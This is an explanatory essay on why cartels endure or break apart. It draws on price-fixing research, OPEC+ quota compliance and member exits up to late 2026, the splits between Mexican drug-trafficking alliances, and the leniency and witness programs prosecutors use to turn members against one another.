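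Levenstein and Suslow suspect that a price war is more often a symptom of a deeper disagreement than the direct cause of a cartel's collapse. It could still destroy a cartel directly, since it costs everyone money and leaves the members angry with one another. When the pipe producer Løgstør refused terms proposed by ABB, the industry's leader, prices in major markets fell by 20 percent. The two firms were fighting over what the agreement should be, and the cartel might have been in danger even if ABB had done nothing. The members kept meeting, however, and the cartel survived.

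If the threat of punishment deters cheating, there is no retaliation to record. Levenstein and Suslow believe that almost all of these cartels threatened to punish cheats, and the ones that retaliated were those in which the threat had already failed to deter someone. The comparison between cartels that retaliated and those that didn't is therefore good evidence that retaliation is a bad sign, but it can't show that cartels would do better without the threat.

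Compensation schemes raise the opposite worry, because fragile cartels may need them more. Zhou tried to account for this with data on 135 cartels that the European Commission had uncovered since 1980. A simple comparison found no clear link between the lysine strategy and how long a cartel lasted. Zhou then used the number of national languages among a cartel's members to help predict whether it used the strategy. The managers who exchange sales figures are often too junior to speak several languages, so cartels with more languages were less likely to use the strategy, for a reason that might be unrelated to their fragility. On this basis, Zhou estimated that the strategy reduced the risk of breakup to less than a seventh of what it would otherwise have been.

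This result is close to Levenstein and Suslow's, but it depends on the assumption that language affects a cartel's survival only through the exchange of figures and payments. Executives who share a language may also trust each other more and bargain more easily. Zhou tried to rule out such explanations, in a paper still marked as preliminary. The lysine example is a good reason to expect compensation to help, but the true effect could be much smaller than either estimate.

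### The cartels that nobody finds

Almost everything known about modern cartels comes from those that got caught. Stigler warned that successful conspiracies are less likely to appear in the record. Researchers have disagreed about how this affects estimates of how long cartels last on average. Some argue that undetected cartels last longer because no prosecutor cuts them short. Levenstein and Suslow think that many are very brief, since a cartel that fails within months may never attract attention.

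Harrington and Wei showed that the average lifespan of discovered cartels can be accurate for cartels in general. This happens if every cartel faces the same yearly risks of collapse and discovery, because the authorities then find the same fraction of cartels at every age.

The average lifespan of discovered cartels is misleading if cartels differ. Suppose that each year half of all cartels have a 5 percent chance of collapsing, the other half have a 50 percent chance, and the authorities find 10 percent of those still running. Most of the fragile cartels collapse before they are found, so the average discovered cartel lasts about 6.3 years, while the average cartel lasts about 4.4. If cartels differ mainly in how well they hide, the average for discovered cartels is too low instead, because careless cartels are caught early and are overrepresented in the sample. Harrington and Wei combined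 their model with data on discovered cartels and concluded that the overall error is probably modest.

They also pointed out that the figure of about 15 percent a year in these studies is an estimate of the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, though many writers treat it as the chance of getting caught. The chance of getting caught may be much lower, and the figure can't be used to work out how many cartels remain hidden.

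Cartels that were never caught could also distort the findings about punishment, because they are missing from the data. In Levenstein and Suslow's sample, the authorities were less than half as likely to break up a cartel in a given year if it retaliated against cheats. A price war looks like competition, so it may reassure customers and investigators. Some cartels may therefore have used price wars successfully for years without being detected.

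## Why has OPEC lasted although its members exceed their quotas?

OPEC has outlived almost all of the price-fixing cartels in the last section, which survived about five years on average. Its founders met in Baghdad in 1960, and since 1982 it has set quotas that its members have usually exceeded. In 2016 an agreement with Russia and several other producers created the wider group called OPEC+.

### How OPEC+ sets and checks quotas

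OPEC+ calculates a country's quota by subtracting a cut from a baseline, which roughly reflects how much oil the country can produce. With a baseline of 4 million barrels a day and a 10 percent cut, a country may produce 3.6 million. If it persuades the others to raise its baseline to 5 million, it may produce 4.5 million under the same cut. Governments therefore have reason to exaggerate their capacity or to build more than they need. *On quota violations of OPEC members* (Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad, 2017) models how members build spare capacity to bargain for a higher quota. Spare capacity also makes it easy for a country to exceed its current quota.

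At the end of 2025, most members shared a cut of 2 million barrels a day, and eight of them still had voluntary cuts totalling another 1.24 million, according to Middle East Online's *OPEC+ agrees to keep oil output unchanged*. Iran, Libya and Venezuela had no quotas.

OPEC tracks its members' production using estimates from outside organizations, such as the energy data company Argus Media, rather than the members' own figures. It calls these organizations secondary sources. A committee of ministers is supposed to meet every two months to monitor the agreement, according to Alriyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*. The estimates leave some room for argument, such as whether to count all the oil a country pumps or only what it supplies to the market. But they usually show who is cheating, whereas price-fixing firms often have to guess.

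OPEC's members can do little when they learn that one of them has exceeded its quota. OPEC makes decisions by consensus, so a government could veto its own punishment. No court or police force could collect a fine from it. Expelling the country would make things worse, since it would then have no quota limiting its production.

OPEC+ instead asks offenders to compensate by producing less than their quotas later. Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025) reported that eight members promised in November 2025 to make up for everything they had overproduced since January 2024. Unlike the lysine producers, an OPEC+ member that has sold too much pays nobody, so the scheme relies on a government that has already exceeded its quota to produce less than that quota later.

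### How often members exceed their quotas

In a 2014 article, the political scientist Jeff Colgan compared OPEC's quotas with its monthly production from 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole exceeded its total quota 96 percent of the time. Its nine main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10 percent, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's entire output in 2009. When members did keep to their quotas, it was often because of a strike or an accident.

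Quotas could still limit production even if members routinely exceed them. If ministers expect everyone to cheat by 10 percent, they can set the quotas lower to allow for it. Colgan therefore checked whether production rose and fell with the quotas, and found that changes in quotas explained less than 2 percent of the monthly changes in production. He also compared 42 oil-producing countries over about thirty years. After accounting for differences such as the size of their reserves and the risk to investors, he found no clear evidence that OPEC members extracted their oil more slowly than other countries.

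Colgan concluded that OPEC is a political club rather than a true cartel. In his view, its members benefit from being thought to control the price of oil, so they have no reason to correct that impression.

The energy analyst Michael Levi thought this went too far and debated it with Colgan in *Does OPEC Matter?* Levi pointed out that many members may pump all they can while a core group around Saudi Arabia still holds back. Colgan's own statistics, taken at face value, also imply that OPEC withheld about 1.6 million barrels a day, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Colgan replied that this is less than 2 percent of the world market and would raise the price by a few percent at most in the long run. Levi answered that an average over several decades can hide much larger effects in particular years.

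Levi's objection seems right, but it is a better argument for Saudi Arabia's influence than for the quotas' effectiveness. The same is true of research on 13,248 oil fields by the economists John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker. Site Selection's *Cause and Cartel Effect* reports their finding that OPEC had shifted production toward expensive fields. That would be expected if countries with cheap oil were leaving some of it in the ground, but they might do so for their own reasons, with or without a quota.

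Quint and Venditti (2023), in *The Influence of OPEC+ on Oil Prices*, estimated that without the cuts, the price would have been about $4 a barrel, or 6 percent, lower on average between 2017 and 2020, after Russia joined. They call this effect small and attribute that to members straying from their quotas. Still, an agreement that members often break can evidently be worth having, since an extra $4 a barrel brings in $160 million a day for countries that together sell 40 million barrels a day, before subtracting the sales they gave up.

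### Why Saudi Arabia covers for cheats, and why it stops

Saudi Arabia has often cut its production to offset overproduction by others. An example shows why this can be in its interest. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day at $70 each, and every extra 1 percent of supply lowers the price by 10 percent in the short run. If a small member with a quota of 1.5 million barrels a day produces 1.8 million, the price falls to $67.90, but the member's daily income rises from $105 million to about $122 million.

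If Saudi Arabia is producing 12 million barrels a day, the lower price costs it about $25 million a day. It can restore the price by cutting its own output by 300,000 barrels a day, which costs it only $21 million. Leaving aside the cost of pumping, Saudi Arabia does better to offset the cheating than to ignore it.

The small member and all the others can work this out too. As they produce more, Saudi Arabia has to keep cutting its own output, and the policy pays less and less. Once Saudi output has shrunk to 3 million barrels a day, ignoring the same violation costs the country about $6 million a day, while covering for it still costs $21 million, so Saudi Arabia has good reason to stop.

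Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day at the start of the 1980s to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985, while other members ignored their quotas. The Saudis then more than doubled production in 1986, and prices tumbled, according to Carnegie Endowment (2015). Flooding the market in this way is the closest thing OPEC has to a punishment for exceeding quotas.

### Three price wars

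Saudi Arabia has let prices collapse three times, but only the first was mainly a response to members that exceeded their quotas.

| | 1985–86 | 2014–16 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Members overproduced while Saudi output shrank | American shale producers took market share | Russia refused a deeper cut as Covid reduced demand |
| Price of a barrel | About $27 to about $10 | Above $110 to below $30 | About $50 to below $20 |
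| Cost to Saudi Arabia | Lower oil income despite higher sales | A budget deficit of nearly $100 billion in 2015 | Lower oil income, soon followed by a tripled sales tax |
| What followed | New quotas, which members soon exceeded | The agreement with Russia, with many violations | A record joint cut, then renewed overproduction by some members |

In the first price war, Saudi output roughly doubled while the price of oil fell by more than 60 percent, which would have reduced the country's income by about a quarter. Countries that had kept to their quotas also lost money because of the low price. The members agreed on new quotas at the end of 1986. But Colgan's figures on overproduction cover the two decades after that, so the punishment can't have had much lasting effect on compliance.

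The second began on November 27, 2014, when OPEC decided not to cut production although prices were already falling. *The Death of OPEC?* (2017) describes this as a Saudi bet that the American shale industry couldn't cope with cheap oil.

The shale industry survived, though many companies went bankrupt, and Saudi Arabia went back to cutting production at the end of 2016, this time with Russia's help.

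The 2020 price war, which lasted about a month, was a quarrel over what to agree next, much like the one between the pipe producers ABB and Løgstør. Quint and Venditti point out that lockdowns had started the fall in prices before the price war added to it, so nobody can say exactly how much damage the Saudis did. The record cut that followed is weak evidence that flooding the market works, because collapsing demand gave Russia plenty of reason to come back anyway.

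OPEC+ also raised production rapidly from April 2025, although prices were already low. Ferrari Minesso and Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Shifts in OPEC+ behaviour and downside risks to oil prices*, write that some earlier increases seemed intended to enforce quotas. If the 2025 increase had the same purpose, it did not get Kazakhstan to keep to its quota.

### Kazakhstan cheats and stays

Kazakhstan exceeded its quota by more than any other member in 2025. It produced an average of 1.78 million barrels a day against a quota of about 1.47 million, according to Geopolitical Monitor. A new project at the Tengiz field, which the American company Chevron operates, had just added about 260,000 barrels a day.

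The Kazakh government has limited control over the country's oil production. Foreign companies run the three fields that supply about 70 percent of its oil, and they want a return on their investment. In March 2025 the president dismissed his energy minister after talks with Chevron and ExxonMobil failed to produce any cuts. Iraq has a similar problem with its semi-autonomous Kurdish region. Threatening either government may do little to change the behavior of the people who pump the oil.

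In January 2026 OPEC published a schedule for Kazakhstan to compensate for producing above its quota. Geopolitical Monitor gives the total as 3.49 million barrels a day "cumulatively" through June, which seems to be the sum of the monthly cuts. If so, Kazakhstan would have to produce an average of about 580,000 barrels a day less than its quota over six months. But in April it produced 1.72 million barrels a day, 140,000 above its target, according to Argus Media.

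### The United Arab Emirates leaves

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1, 2026, after almost 60 years as a member. *What Does the UAE's Departure Mean for OPEC+?* (Connelly, 2026) explains that the country could produce 4.85 million barrels a day but had a quota of just under 3.5 million. In 2025 it used only 66 percent of its capacity, compared with 77 percent in Saudi Arabia and 84 percent in Kuwait. The UAE had been expanding its capacity under a $150 billion spending plan, so it was expensive to leave wells idle and tempting to use them.

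In the example above, a country that raised its output from 3.5 to 4.85 million barrels a day would lower the price from $70 to about $60.50. It would still earn about $49 million more a day if nobody retaliated.

Retaliation was unlikely in May because the Iran war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most of the Gulf's oil. Saudi Arabia could hardly flood the market when it was struggling to export what it already produced. The UAE couldn't export much more at first either, so the announcement of its exit barely moved prices. Neil Quilliam of the research institute Chatham House told The National that the exit had always been more about "timing than intent".

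### When a war keeps everyone below quota

The war also made the usual measure of compliance meaningless. In April 2026 the 18 countries with targets produced 26 million barrels a day, 11 million less than they were allowed. Iraq, which had regularly exceeded its quota, produced 1.4 million against a target of 4.3 million because it had no way to export more, not because its discipline had improved.

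Production recovered enough during the autumn that quotas were about to matter again. By October the OPEC+ countries with quotas were supplying only 1.1 million barrels a day less than before the war, and Iraq was reportedly producing over 300,000 barrels a day more than in February, according to Johnston's *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)*.

OPEC+ hired outside consultants to assess what each country could produce, and planned to use their figures to set baselines for 2027. This was supposed to remove some of the bargaining, but members began to dispute the assessments. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reported that the consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, and that both Iraq and Kazakhstan complained that their figures were too low.

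On November 29, 2026, the ministers postponed the decision. Talks with the consultants will continue until the end of March 2027, and the ministers will next meet on June 6, according to IranOilGas Network's *OPEC+ postpones 2027 oil production decisions amid internal disagreements and market uncertainty* (2026). Delegates said existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter.

Those targets may not restrain anyone. In *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*, Waters cites a forecast by the consultancy Rystad Energy for the 17 countries that still have quotas. Rystad expects them to produce about 32.3 million barrels a day, which is below their combined target of 34.45 million but well above the 28.5 million it expects buyers to want. The members could all obey their quotas and still produce far too much oil to support the price.

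A day after the meeting, Reuters reported that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. American officials had encouraged it to leave, according to Ya Libnan's *Iraq considering suspending OPEC membership* (2026). Iraq's oil ministry denied any such plan and called its objections to the review "purely technical".

### Why do members stay?

Higher oil prices can't fully explain why a country stays in OPEC, because it would receive the same prices if it left. American producers have benefited from OPEC+ cuts for years without a quota. A large producer might worry that its departure would make the agreement collapse, but Gabon, which produces about 200,000 barrels a day, has no such worry.

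Political benefits better explain why the smaller members stay. Colgan found that OPEC members had diplomatic representation from about nine more countries than similar oil producers outside the group. Ecuador gained 18 embassies or consulates in the five years after it rejoined in 2007. Argus Media reports that small African members value the international recognition, and that most members rely on Saudi Arabia's knowledge of the oil market. Despite these benefits, Ecuador left again in 2020 because it needed the money from producing more oil.

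Membership also places little burden on a country that ignores its quota. This may best explain why Kazakhstan stayed while overproducing, whereas the UAE left after keeping more of its capacity idle than any other member. Kazakhstan has another reason for caution, since about 80 percent of its crude oil reaches the market through a pipeline across Russia. The leverage this gives Russia may help keep Kazakhstan in the group, but it hasn't made Kazakhstan comply with its quota.

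Finally, members can leave without punishment, unlike a Sicilian mafioso or a member of Nuestra Familia. Indonesia suspended its membership in 2016 rather than accept a cut of 37,000 barrels a day, and Angola left in 2024 after a dispute over its target. Because unhappy members can leave, their disputes are less likely to destroy the organization. But this also weakens the quotas, since any member can threaten to leave unless the others offer it better terms. Iraq reportedly wants a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day. That is a million more than the consultants think it can produce, so granting that quota might keep Iraq in OPEC without limiting its production.

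## Why did Mexico's drug-trafficking alliances break up?

When Mexican drug traffickers broke with their partners, a war usually followed, whereas the United Arab Emirates left OPEC without being attacked. The Sinaloa group and the Beltrán Leyva brothers began fighting each other in 2008, and the Gulf Cartel and its armed wing, the Zetas, did so in 2010. Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015) count more than 60,000 drug-related murders after 2006, the vast majority from fighting between cartels, in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*.

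### When officials sold protection

From the 1940s until the late 1980s, corrupt officials kept Mexico's traffickers in order. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) dominated national and state government, and many of its officials sold protection. *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia* (Snyder and Durán Martínez, 2009) explains that officials left alone the traffickers who paid them and enforced the law against those traffickers' rivals. In return, the protected traffickers shared their profits, avoided public violence and informed on anyone who smuggled drugs without permission.

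Traffickers and officials could punish each other for cheating. Officials could imprison a trafficker who stopped paying or started a gunfight, and traffickers would stop bribing an official who took the money but made arrests anyway. These threats worked because both sides expected to deal with each other for years.

Officials also had reason to keep several trafficking groups in business. Suppose an official would earn a promotion worth $1 million to him by shutting down a group. If his area has only one group, it can satisfy him by paying slightly more than $1 million. If there are two, he can threaten to shut down either one and keep collecting from the other, so each may pay up to what it would lose by being shut down, say $10 million. One group might offer him extra to destroy its rival, but it would then cut his payment to just over $1 million. The official is better off refusing,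 and making peace between the groups if a war threatens to leave him with only one.

Snyder and Durán Martínez argue that reforms meant to reduce corruption helped destroy this system. In 1985 the government closed the Federal Security Directorate, which had itself taken part in trafficking. It later fired many corrupt police officers and transferred others more often. An official who might lose his post next month had little reason to honor a long-term agreement, so he took as much as he could from a single deal.

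In 1996 the federal Attorney General's Office divided Mexico's states among three new offices, without grouping neighboring states together. Sinaloa, Durango and Chihuahua border one another, but each came under a different office. A trafficker moving cocaine through all three had to work out whom to bribe in each, and nobody could guarantee him safe passage for the whole trip. The Gulf Cartel created its first paramilitary group in 1997.

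### Did new governors start the wars?

The PRI was also losing elections. The National Action Party (PAN) won the governorship of Baja California in 1989. Trejo and Ley's *Votes, Drugs, and Violence* (2020) notes that the first major war between cartels broke out in Tijuana, in the same state.

Trejo and Ley (2017), in *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?*, found that murders between cartels from 1995 to 2006 were strongly associated with the spread of opposition governors. This association alone doesn't prove that the new governors caused the violence, since voters may turn to the opposition because violence is already rising. But Trejo and Ley also interviewed opposition governors, who had removed senior and mid-level officials from the state police and prosecutors' offices that had protected traffickers. The cartels then built private militias to defend themselves, and later used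 them to take territory from rivals.

Snyder and Durán Martínez had weaker evidence. They found that neighboring states had similar homicide rates from 1981 to 1996, as they would expect if officials coordinated enforcement nationally, and that this pattern disappeared in 1997. But they couldn't separate drug killings from other murders in those years, and they call the result tentative. The national murder rate isn't a good measure of cartel conflict either, because it was falling in the 1990s while the cartels were starting their wars, according to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo.

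The loss of official protection explains why traffickers had armies by 2008 and why no official could make peace between them, but not the timing of the two breaks. The PRI still governed Sinaloa and Tamaulipas, the Gulf Cartel's home state, when those alliances collapsed.

### What the partners could withhold

After Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán escaped from prison in 2001, he and Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada worked with several other traffickers from Sinaloa, including the Beltrán Leyva brothers, who were distant relatives of Guzmán. By most accounts, the brothers contributed gunmen and the contacts they paid in the police and army, while Guzmán and Zambada contributed cocaine suppliers and smuggling routes.

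A partner who felt cheated could stop supplying cocaine, recall his gunmen, close a route or stop passing on warnings of police raids. Calderón and colleagues point out that a cartel that controlled a port or border crossing could tax other groups' shipments as well as move its own, which made such control especially valuable.

These threats were dangerous to use. A partner who lost access to a crossing might try to seize it. Each side also had paid contacts who could arrest the other side's leaders, so any arrest might be the result of a betrayal.

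### The arrest that split the Sinaloa alliance

On January 21, 2008, soldiers arrested Alfredo Beltrán Leyva in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa. His brothers, led by Arturo, suspected that Guzmán had turned him in. In April a judge freed Guzmán's son Iván Archivaldo from prison, which the brothers could easily take for Guzmán's reward for the betrayal. Gunmen from the two sides were soon fighting in Culiacán, and on May 8 gunmen killed another of Guzmán's sons, Edgar. Arturo allied himself with the Zetas, who had been Guzmán's enemies.

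Nobody has publicly proved that Guzmán betrayed Alfredo, but the brothers didn't need proof to become dangerous. Suppose they had thought there was a 20 percent chance that Guzmán would inform on Alfredo. If the army had an 80 percent chance of catching Alfredo with a tip and a 10 percent chance without one, the arrest should have raised their suspicion to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67 percent.

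Even if Guzmán was innocent, he could then expect an attack, which gave him a reason to strike first. The suspicion was also reasonable, because a lawyer for the Sinaloa group had spent years giving American drug agents information about rival traffickers, as US court filings later revealed.

Nobody in the alliance could judge the dispute and enforce the ruling. Zambada was Guzmán's closest partner, so the brothers had little reason to accept his judgment. Juan José Esparragoza, another senior trafficker, had a reputation as a peacemaker, but he couldn't punish whichever side ignored him. Mexican traffickers had no standing commission like the American Mafia's, and even a commission would have struggled to find out who had called the army.

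### The enforcers who stopped obeying

The Zetas began as the Gulf Cartel's internal enforcement arm (Borderland Beat, 2012). Most of their first members were deserters from the army's special forces recruited by the Gulf leader, Osiel Cárdenas Guillén. The army captured Cárdenas in 2003, and the government extradited him to the United States in 2007. By then the Zetas had their own leader, Heriberto Lazcano, and their own income.

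The Gulf Cartel had relied on the Zetas to punish people who cheated it, so it had nobody equally strong to punish the Zetas. In January 2010, by most accounts, Gulf gunmen killed a Zeta commander, Sergio Peña Mendoza, in the border city of Reynosa. Miguel Treviño, the Zetas' second-in-command, demanded that the Gulf leader Eduardo Costilla hand over the killer. Costilla refused, and within weeks the two groups were at war across Tamaulipas.

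A California prison gang might have handed over the accused man to avoid a riot. But he was a Gulf commander, and giving him up would have shown Costilla's other commanders that Costilla wouldn't protect them. The Zetas could hardly let the murder of one of their commanders go unpunished without inviting more.

The Zetas also had reason to suspect their former boss, Cárdenas. He had been cooperating with the US authorities and knew a great deal about the men he had recruited. In February 2010 a Houston court sentenced him to 25 years at a closed hearing. The Gulf Cartel now turned to Guzmán's group, an old enemy, for help against the Zetas. The Zetas kept their alliance with the Beltrán Leyvas, also former enemies, who were fighting their old partner Guzmán.

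### What happens when the government removes a leader?

One breakup began with an arrest, and the other followed the extradition of the man who had held the two groups together. President Felipe Calderón, who took office in December 2006, made capturing cartel leaders central to his policy. His critics blamed that policy for the rise in killings, while his defenders replied that the government sent troops to places where wars had already begun.

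Gabriela Calderón and colleagues tried to settle this by studying the capture or killing of 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants in 73 municipalities between December 2006 and December 2010. They compared each municipality with a weighted mix of places where no leader or lieutenant had been captured or killed but where homicides had followed a similar path beforehand. They measured drug-related killings using the death certificates of murdered men aged 15 to 39, since these best matched the government's own figures.

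Killings followed similar trends in the two sets of places until a leader was removed, then rose where that had happened and stayed higher for the next six months and the six after that. García-Ponce (2026), in *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox*, puts the increase at over 30 percent in the first six months. A municipality with five such killings a month would have about nine more over those six months.

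Removing a lieutenant increased violence only in places on the transport network. Killings of males aged 15 to 39 rose for a shorter time than killings of other people, possibly because local gunmen who had lost their supervisor turned to kidnapping and extortion. Calderón and colleagues could follow only 8 of the 18 leader removals for more than a year, so they can't tell how long the effects last. They also can't fully rule out that new quarrels led to both the captures and the killings.

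Phillips's *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* (2015) found a different initial pattern, in which violence fell briefly, then rose over the longer term as groups split and new ones formed. The brief fall followed arrests, particularly of mid-level leaders, but not government killings of leaders. Phillips has also written that capturing a top leader more often makes violence spike, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to. Neither study gives much support to the idea that removing a top leader brings lasting peace.

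The alliances broke up partly because many promises depended on the person who made them. Suppose a boss borrows another group's gunmen to capture a border crossing and promises to pay for them in ten yearly installments. His successor would already have the crossing and might refuse to pay. If the boss has a 5 percent chance each year of being gone before the next payment, the lender can expect about 7.6 payments from him. If the chance is 30 percent, the lender can expect only about 2.3 and may do better to keep the crossing.

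The threat of capture can therefore damage an alliance before the government catches anyone. Castillo and Kronick (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War*, using a model in which killing leaders makes the remaining bosses short-sighted. García-Ponce suggests that an arrested leader may keep some influence from prison, which would help explain why Phillips found a pause after arrests but not after killings.

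But losing a leader doesn't always break an alliance. Mexico extradited Guzmán in January 2017, yet his sons and Zambada remained partners for another seven years. Zambada was still free and could honor their agreements.

### Were they fighting over routes?

Drug-related killings were concentrated in places useful for smuggling. Between December 2006 and 2010, half of them happened in twenty municipalities, and a fifth happened in Ciudad Juárez alone, across the border from El Paso.

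The economist Melissa Dell compared municipalities where the PAN, President Calderón's party, had narrowly won the mayor's office with others where it had narrowly lost. The two groups should be similar on average, except that PAN mayors were more likely to help the federal government. Drug-related violence rose substantially after the narrow PAN victories. Dell concluded that crackdowns had weakened the local traffickers and encouraged rivals to seize their territory. She also used a model of the road network to predict where traffickers would reroute their drugs, and found more violence along those routes too.

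Calderón and colleagues object that Dell had no direct measure of what the government did after these elections. Her comparison is still good evidence that the mayor's party affected violence, but weaker evidence that it did so through arrests.

The location of routes helps explain where traffickers fought more than when they fought, since Juárez was just as close to Texas in the 1990s. But the routes may have become more valuable because Colombia began seizing more cocaine in 2006. If seizures cut a shipment from 100 kilograms to 90 and raise the price from $20,000 to $25,000 a kilogram, the shipment's value rises from $2 million to $2.25 million. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, cited by Calderón and colleagues, found that Colombian seizures raised cocaine prices and gave Mexican cartels more reason to fight over routes.

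The three explanations are largely compatible. Traffickers who had lost official protection built armies, and higher prices gave them more to fight over. Arrests then made their partners' promises less reliable. The arrest best explains the timing of the 2008 break. The timing of the 2010 break is less clear, because the war began three years after Cárdenas's extradition.

### The Sinaloa war since 2024

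On July 25, 2024, Joaquín Guzmán López, one of El Chapo's sons, seized Zambada and flew him to the United States, where agents arrested them both. Zambada later claimed he had gone to a meeting to help settle a dispute between two politicians. The seizure removed the alliance's most senior figure and made it clear who had betrayed him.

In September 2024, Zambada's faction, known as the Mayiza, went to war with Guzmán's sons, the Chapitos. By May 2026 the authorities had recorded 3,244 homicides (about 160 a month) and 3,836 disappearances tied to the conflict, according to Latin Times' *La Mayiza Gains Ground Against Los Chapitos Following Rocha Moya Indictment* (2026).

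Official protection seems to matter in this war too. Latin Times reports that the Mayiza gained ground after the indictment of Rubén Rocha Moya, who became governor of Sinaloa in 2021. A businessman with alleged cartel ties said the Chapitos had lost the government's protection in some places. An indictment isn't a conviction, and one businessman's word is weak evidence, but his explanation resembles Trejo and Ley's account of the 1990s.

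The war also revived the feud of 2008. *El Chapo Isidro y Los Mayos* (Flores, 2026) describes how Fausto Isidro "Chapo Isidro" Meza Flores, heir to the Beltrán Leyva organization, sided with Zambada's son, Ismael Zambada Sicairos, against El Chapo's sons, the Chapitos. Meza Flores used the war to expand in northern Sinaloa. Press reports in 2025 described the Chapitos turning to the Jalisco cartel, another old enemy. *Guerra por el Cártel de Sinaloa* (Tapia Sandoval, 2026) reports four factions and more than 20 cells as of July 2026.

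Mexican forces captured Meza Flores and 15 of his men on November 20, 2026. The violence that followed killed 11 people (Global News, *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader, killing 11*, 2026). Dittmar writes that Meza Flores's arrest threatens the Mayiza's advantage and that the war shows no sign of ending (*Chapo Isidro's Capture Shakes Up the Sinaloa Cartel War*, 2026). On November 26, the government announced the arrest of another man linked to the Mayiza (Sheldon, *MEXICO*, 2026).

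### Why Jalisco has held together so far

The Jalisco New Generation Cartel also lost its leader, but it has not split in the same way. Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as "El Mencho", died on February 22, 2026, after soldiers wounded him in a raid. Within hours, cartel members were burning vehicles and blocking roads in 20 states, according to García-Ponce.

In July the US government named El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the new leader. Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann (2026), in *US Names El Mencho's Successor*, doubted that the succession was settled. A month later Sanchez (2026), in *A seis meses de la muerte de "El Mencho"*, described Valencia as having absolute power. In late November *Cárteles se reconfiguran* (2026), an Associated Press report in Diario de Yucatán, contrasted Jalisco's increasingly united command with the divisions in Sinaloa.

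García-Ponce had suggested in March that the cartel's structure might help it survive. It worked like a network of regional franchises, so local bosses already ran their own territory and could keep doing so without fighting over the top job. The way Oseguera died may also have helped. Soldiers killed him in a raid, whereas a partner's son had kidnapped Zambada, so the Jalisco bosses had less reason to blame one another.

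Nine months is too short a time to be confident that the cartel will stay united. Valencia's deputies are also at risk. According to Cuarto Poder's *Después de Nemesio, cómo quedó estructura de grupo criminal*, the US government listed two men directly below Valencia, and the Mexican navy has already arrested one of them, Audias Flores Silva.

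## How do prosecutors turn members against one another?

The Beltrán Leyva brothers went to war with Joaquín Guzmán because they suspected him of informing. Prosecutors can create that kind of suspicion on purpose, because people who commit a crime together all hold evidence against one another. Criminals sometimes use this evidence to keep a partner honest, as described earlier. Usually none of them can safely take it to the police, because a man who reports his own robbery also goes to prison. But a prosecutor can offer one of them immunity, which lets him give evidence against his partners without going to prison himself.

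### Why silence is fragile

Suppose the police arrest two smugglers and question them separately. Each faces ten years in prison if convicted, but if both stay silent, the prosecutor has only a 20 percent chance of convicting them, so each would serve two years on average. Neither has a reason to confess unless the prosecutor offers something in return.

Now the prosecutor promises to free the first man who confesses and to use his testimony to convict the other. An informer still loses his trade and his friends and may have to hide. Suppose he considers this as bad as three years in prison. If both men rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect five years in prison on average, plus losses as bad as another three.

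| Cost to a smuggler, in years | His partner stays silent | His partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| He stays silent | 2 | 10 |
| He confesses | 3 | 8 |

Silence is still best for the two of them together, and a smuggler who is sure his partner will stay silent will do the same. But if he thinks there is a chance p that his partner will confess, his expected sentence is 2 + 8p if he stays silent and 3 + 5p if he confesses. He does better to confess once p exceeds one third. His partner can make the same calculation, so each also has to worry about how much the other doubts him.

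More evidence makes silence harder to sustain. If the chance of conviction without a confession rises to 25 percent, a smuggler should confess once p exceeds one fifth. Above 30 percent, he should confess even if he trusts his partner completely. Longer sentences have the same effect. If the men faced 40 years, a smuggler who stayed silent would serve eight years on average even if his partner also kept quiet, while one who confessed would still serve only three.

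### Three ways to reward a confession

| | Who can benefit | What the witness gets |
|---|---|---|
| US leniency for price fixing | The first firm to report | Immunity from criminal charges |
| Italy's 1991 law | Any mafia member who gives important help | 12 to 20 years instead of life, or a cut of a third to a half in a shorter sentence; protection and an allowance |
| US racketeering law with witness protection | Any member with whom prosecutors choose to bargain | Fewer charges or a shorter sentence; a new name and home |

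The US Department of Justice has had a leniency program since 1978. At first officials decided case by case which firms to spare, and only about one firm a year applied. In 1993 the department promised immunity to the first firm to report a cartel that the department wasn't already investigating. A firm could also qualify after an investigation had begun if the department still lacked the evidence for a conviction. Applications rose to about three a month. In the United States, the second firm to report can only bargain for a smaller penalty, whereas the European Union, which started its own program in 1996, also reduces the fines of later firms that bring useful evidence. Customers can still sue a firm that has immunity, so confessing usually still costs the firm money.

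Mafiosi had been confessing for years before Italy passed its law. Leonardo Vitale confessed in 1973, but doctors declared him mentally ill, and most of the men he had named went free. Gunmen killed him in 1984, soon after his release.

That same year Tommaso Buscetta, whom Brazil had just extradited, began talking to the judge Giovanni Falcone. Buscetta described Cosa Nostra's families, rules and commission, which allowed prosecutors to present hundreds of crimes as the work of a single organization. Another mafioso, Salvatore Contorno, confirmed much of his account. The trial opened in February 1986 in a fortified courtroom beside Palermo's prison, with about 475 defendants. In December 1987 the court convicted more than 330 of them and gave 19 life sentences. Italy's highest court upheld most of the verdicts in January 1992.

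Italy had no witness protection program when Buscetta began cooperating, so the American authorities protected him. The 1991 law created one. A 2001 reform gave collaborators six months to tell prosecutors everything important they know, which makes it harder for them to offer new accusations later in exchange for favors.

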